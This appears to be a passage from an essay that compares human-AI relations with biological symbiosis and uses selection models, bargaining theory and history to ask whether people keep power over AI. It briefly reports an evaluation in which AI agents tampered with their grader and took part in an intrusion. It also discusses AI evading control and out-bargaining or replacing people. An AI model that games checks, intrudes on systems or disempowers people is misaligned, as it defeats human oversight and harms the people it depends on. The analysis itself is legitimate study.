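Conditional reward could work for or against people. An AI system that directed human workers and watched through every worker's camera might be able to reward each person for what that person did. Soybeans, by contrast, penalise whole nodules, so a bad strain of bacteria can escape the penalty by sharing a nodule with good ones. In Frean and Abraham's model, a host that can judge symbionts individually gets full cooperation by giving each one barely more than it gives up by cooperating.

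People could also reward AI systems that treated them well. In 1863, the writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would be kind to people because they depended on people to exist. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, test this idea with a mathematical model of natural selection among AI systems, without assuming that the systems care about people or plan to cooperate.

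In the model, families of AI systems compete to make more copies of themselves. Each copy either puts all its resources into copying or spends a fraction *c* of them on something that benefits people. In each cycle of training and use, there is a chance *p* that a problem, such as a failure of shared hardware, affects every copy in the family at once. People then restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*.

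A family that never helps grows faster in normal cycles but recovers badly from failures. Growth compounds, so one severe loss can cancel the gains from many good cycles. Selection can therefore favour a family in which some copies help people, as a kind of insurance. If people offer no rewards in normal cycles, the share of copies that help settles at

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *q*)/(2*s* − 1)

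or at zero if this is negative, and at one if it is greater than one. Here *q* is the family's ability to restore itself, divided by people's ability to restore it. The table uses a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost of helping, values from one of Lo and Zhao's examples.

| How accurately people favour helpful copies (*s*) | AI can't restore itself | AI restores itself 10% as well as people can | AI restores itself 20% as well |
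|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% help | 10% help | 0.4% help |
| 95% | 15% help | 4% help | none help |
| 90% | 8% help | none help | none help |
| 85% | none help | none help | none help |

Even if AI depends completely on people and people never misjudge it, only a fifth of the copies help. These values are illustrative, but whatever the values, an AI family gains nothing by helping people who would restore its unhelpful rivals just as readily. Butler's argument therefore fails unless people favor AI systems that help them over those that don't.

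Regular rewards can work better than rescue after a failure. If helpful copies receive enough extra resources in normal cycles to make up for what they lose by helping, selection favours families in which every copy helps. Frean and Abraham's model has a similar condition, that the extra help a symbiont receives for cooperating must outweigh what it gives up.

Lo and Zhao also show how the insurance could lose its value. In one example, failures happen in 5% of cycles, helping carries a 10% penalty and people are 95% accurate. About 45% of copies help as long as helping people provides more protection per unit of resources than investing in self-repair. Once self-repair becomes the better investment, the share drops straight to zero. A growing AI population can have a similar effect without any new technology. If people can provide only a fixed amount of help and the number of copies doubles,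 each copy can expect half as much. In the model, if AI can keep growing without human help, this dilution eventually eliminates helpfulness permanently.

The insurance argument also assumes that copies in the same family act independently. If they all make the same choice in each cycle, selection generally favours either always helping or never helping. Real copies of an AI model share code and training, so this may be a serious limitation.

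People would also have to recognise good treatment by AI systems. In Lo and Zhao's model, harsh penalties can favour AI systems that merely look helpful or evade control. They cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. Aphids face no comparable risk, because *Buchnera* can't study how they distribute food.

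### Would people and AI share a reproductive fate?

*Buchnera* passes only from mother aphid to offspring, so its success depends on the aphid's reproduction. People and AI have no comparable link today. Companies copy a model because it is useful or profitable, regardless of how many children its users have.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment on how such a connection might arise. Researchers grew two strains of bacteria together in 60 small wells. One strain glowed red, and the other glowed green and grew faster. Every 48 hours, they discarded half of the communities and used each survivor to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the green strain took over every community within 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mix of colours, both strains persisted.

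The experiment shows that selection on pairs can preserve a partner that would otherwise lose out, but the researchers had to impose that selection. Rainey imagines society doing something similar by giving each child an AI system derived from their parents' AI systems. Selection on these pairs could then make people and AI increasingly dependent on each other, until society no longer had to enforce the arrangement.

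Businesses might provide a more realistic route. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* suggests that a company could store its routines and decision-making in AI, then copy them to new companies that recruit their own workers. Competition could then favour the companies that most reliably produced new companies resembling themselves. But these workers would not descend from the parent company's workers, so they would resemble symbionts that each host picks up from the environment. Rainey expects such companies to select and retain people who comply with the AI's routines. This process does not require the workers to be well paid or free.

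Humans and AI don't currently reproduce together, and people might not get what they want if they did. *Buchnera*'s dependence on the aphid's offspring helps its lineage continue but gives it no control over where it lives. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a human–AI pair could have some properties of an evolutionary individual without sharing a single mind.

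### Does it help to be slow?

The Red King effect seems to offer people some hope. In Frean and Abraham's model, the partner that adapts quickly ends up serving the slow one. Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 AI generations pass in one human generation, if each AI generation is a cycle of training and use. People might therefore expect AI to become highly cooperative while they give it little in return.

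That model assumes the fast partner adjusts to whatever the slow one offers. An AI system with foresight could instead hold out for more or try to change what people offer. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion paper to Lo and Zhao's, compares Darwinian evolution, which the Red King models assume, with Lamarckian evolution and with evolution that the agents direct themselves.

People don't always adapt slowly, either. Their genes change slowly, but a worker can respond to a new pay scheme within days. Hilbe and colleagues explain that a host can keep extorting its symbionts only if it sticks to the same strategy while they adapt. People who change their terms whenever AI resists would lose that advantage. An AI system with a fixed policy might be better at holding out, and people would then adapt to its terms.

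The number of participants matters too. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, found that faster evolution can be favoured when several individuals interact at once, even when slower evolution wins between two. An economy involves billions of people and may involve even more copies of AI systems.

Speed could also help AI end the relationship. If AI systems can go through dozens of generations before today's children have children, they have many chances to learn to do without human work. In the models of Frean and Abraham and of Hilbe and colleagues, the fast partner can't learn to do without the slow one. So the speed argument fails as a reason for optimism and may even reverse, because an AI system that improves quickly, can look ahead and can replace people has the advantage over partners who respond slowly.

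### Losing skills through disuse

People lose skills they don't practise, much as symbionts lose genes they don't use, but people's losses are easier to reverse. *Buchnera* has almost no way to recover a lost gene, whereas a person who has forgotten how to navigate without a phone can relearn it from a book or another person. Skills that nobody has written down, such as those of chip makers, are an exception.

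People can lose skills much faster than bacteria lose genes. *Vidania* took hundreds of millions of years to lose most of its ability to make amino acids for planthoppers. A trade can disappear in a few decades if young people stop entering it.

Slonczewski's comparison with mitochondrial genes works better for skills that AI learns from people. Once the nucleus had a working copy of a mitochondrial gene, the cell could lose the original. Likewise, a worker who demonstrates a task for a robot helps make a copy of the skill, and somebody else controls that copy. The economy can then do without the worker's version. But a worker doesn't lose the skill when the robot learns it, and people can choose to keep practising. Militaries, for example, could train some staff to work without AI in case it fails.

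Disuse of skills therefore weakens people's bargaining position, because they become easier to replace when those skills exist elsewhere and find it harder to leave once they can no longer do the work themselves.

### What people can do that bacteria can't

Unlike bacteria such as *Buchnera*, people can refuse to work now to get better terms later, and they can coordinate that refusal. If everyone who repairs power lines for an AI-run economy stopped work, AI systems might have to offer them better terms before the grid failed.

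People still have to stop others from benefiting without taking part. In Lo and Zhao's model of a version of this problem, checking how AI systems behave burdens the people who do it, but everyone may benefit if the systems behave better. When the benefit is fully shared, selection favours people who leave the checking to others. Checking can persist if those who do it get enough extra benefit themselves, but usually only once enough people are already doing it.

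In the model, people inherit their willingness to check AI from their parents, which is unrealistic over the next few decades. But people who choose whether to join a strike face a similar problem, and they have solutions that bacteria lack, including unions, taxes and laws that make everyone contribute.

Binding agreements could help both people and AI systems. In the earlier example based on Frean and Abraham's model, a miserly host and its symbiont produced much less together than two fully cooperative partners. People and AI systems could agree to cooperate and divide the gain, but someone would have to enforce the agreement. If AI systems controlled the courts and police, people would need another way to deter violations. They might keep control of some essential infrastructure or rely on rival AI systems to punish any that broke the agreement.

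Foresight gives people opportunities that bacteria don't have, but AI systems could use it too. Unlike hosts, they could prepare substitutes before a strike began and make agreements with each other.

Success also means different things for symbionts and people. Biologists usually measure a symbiont's success by how many descendants it leaves, while people care about freedom, comfort and much else. By the biologists' measure, a crowded, closely controlled human population could be more successful than a small population of rich, free people with few children. We could therefore predict the number of human descendants correctly and still know little about how well people would live.

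### Is human history better evidence?

History is probably better evidence than endosymbiosis for predicting how people would use their bargaining power, because it involves people who could plan and organise. It also shows that being necessary doesn't guarantee bargaining power. Plantation economies depended on enslaved workers, who had little power to improve their terms. After the Black Death made labour scarce in fourteenth-century Europe, wages rose in England, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later bound peasants more tightly to the land. Historians disagree about why, but bargaining theory predicts that scarce workers do better when they can leave for another employer. States funded mainly by oil provide evidence about the opposite situation, in which rulers need their citizens less.

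People can also stay comfortable after losing power. Beren, in an essay on gradual disempowerment, notes that many descendants of aristocrats live well even though their families have lost most of their institutional power. Rich societies spend up to about 30% of their income on welfare but only about 0.1% on foreign aid. One possible reason is that welfare recipients can often vote in the country that pays for it, though national loyalty probably matters too. Beren thinks people could stay comfortable under AI if many AI systems shared power and avoided ruthless competition. A single dominant AI system would have no incentive to give people anything unless it had the right values. An important limit of the historical evidence is that past rulers were human and always needed other people for something. Endosymbiosis can at least show what happens when one partner has no goodwill and can eventually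 replace the other entirely.

### Which inferences survive?

The strongest inference is that AI could need human work without needing any particular people. This follows from bargaining theory, and the replacement of endosymbionts in insects shows that the distinction can matter even after a very long partnership. The biological evidence also supports distinguishing survival from influence. Lo and Zhao reach a similar conclusion with a model in which AI that cannot restore itself can't drive the human population to zero, because AI shrinks when fewer people are left to help it. But people may still have too little influence to make AI benefit them.

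It also seems reasonable to infer that people would do better if they could leave and could make their help depend on how AI systems treated them. The biological evidence for this is limited because few studies compare symbionts inside and outside their hosts, but bargaining theory and history strengthen the inference.

The evidence does not support predicting that people will inevitably become like mitochondria. People, unlike mitochondria, can see what is happening to them, and the organisms that survived are a biased sample. We also can't infer from biology how quickly AI could replace people, because a deliberate search for replacements may take years, while evolution took millions of years.

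Several observations could change how much weight the comparison deserves.

| Observation | How it would change the picture |
|---|---|
| Workers essential to AI use a strike to gain lasting influence over how companies use it | People can turn being necessary into power in a way that symbionts can't |
| Companies respond to such strikes mainly by automating the work | Replaceability limits people's gains, as it does for symbionts |
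| AI systems recover from major failures without human help | People have less to withhold |
| AI systems spread without people choosing which ones to copy | People are losing the host's control over reproduction |
| Countries regularly show that they can run essential services without AI | People are keeping their outside option |

Researchers could measure some of these changes before people lost control. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators assess whether an AI deployment has become able to evolve, as well as what the model can do. A similar assessment could measure how much the deployment depends on people. For example, operators could run a data centre for a month without human repairs and record what failed.

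If researchers found bacteria that got more food and left more descendants by withholding something their host needs, that would strengthen the case that necessary partners keep bargaining power, even when they lack foresight.
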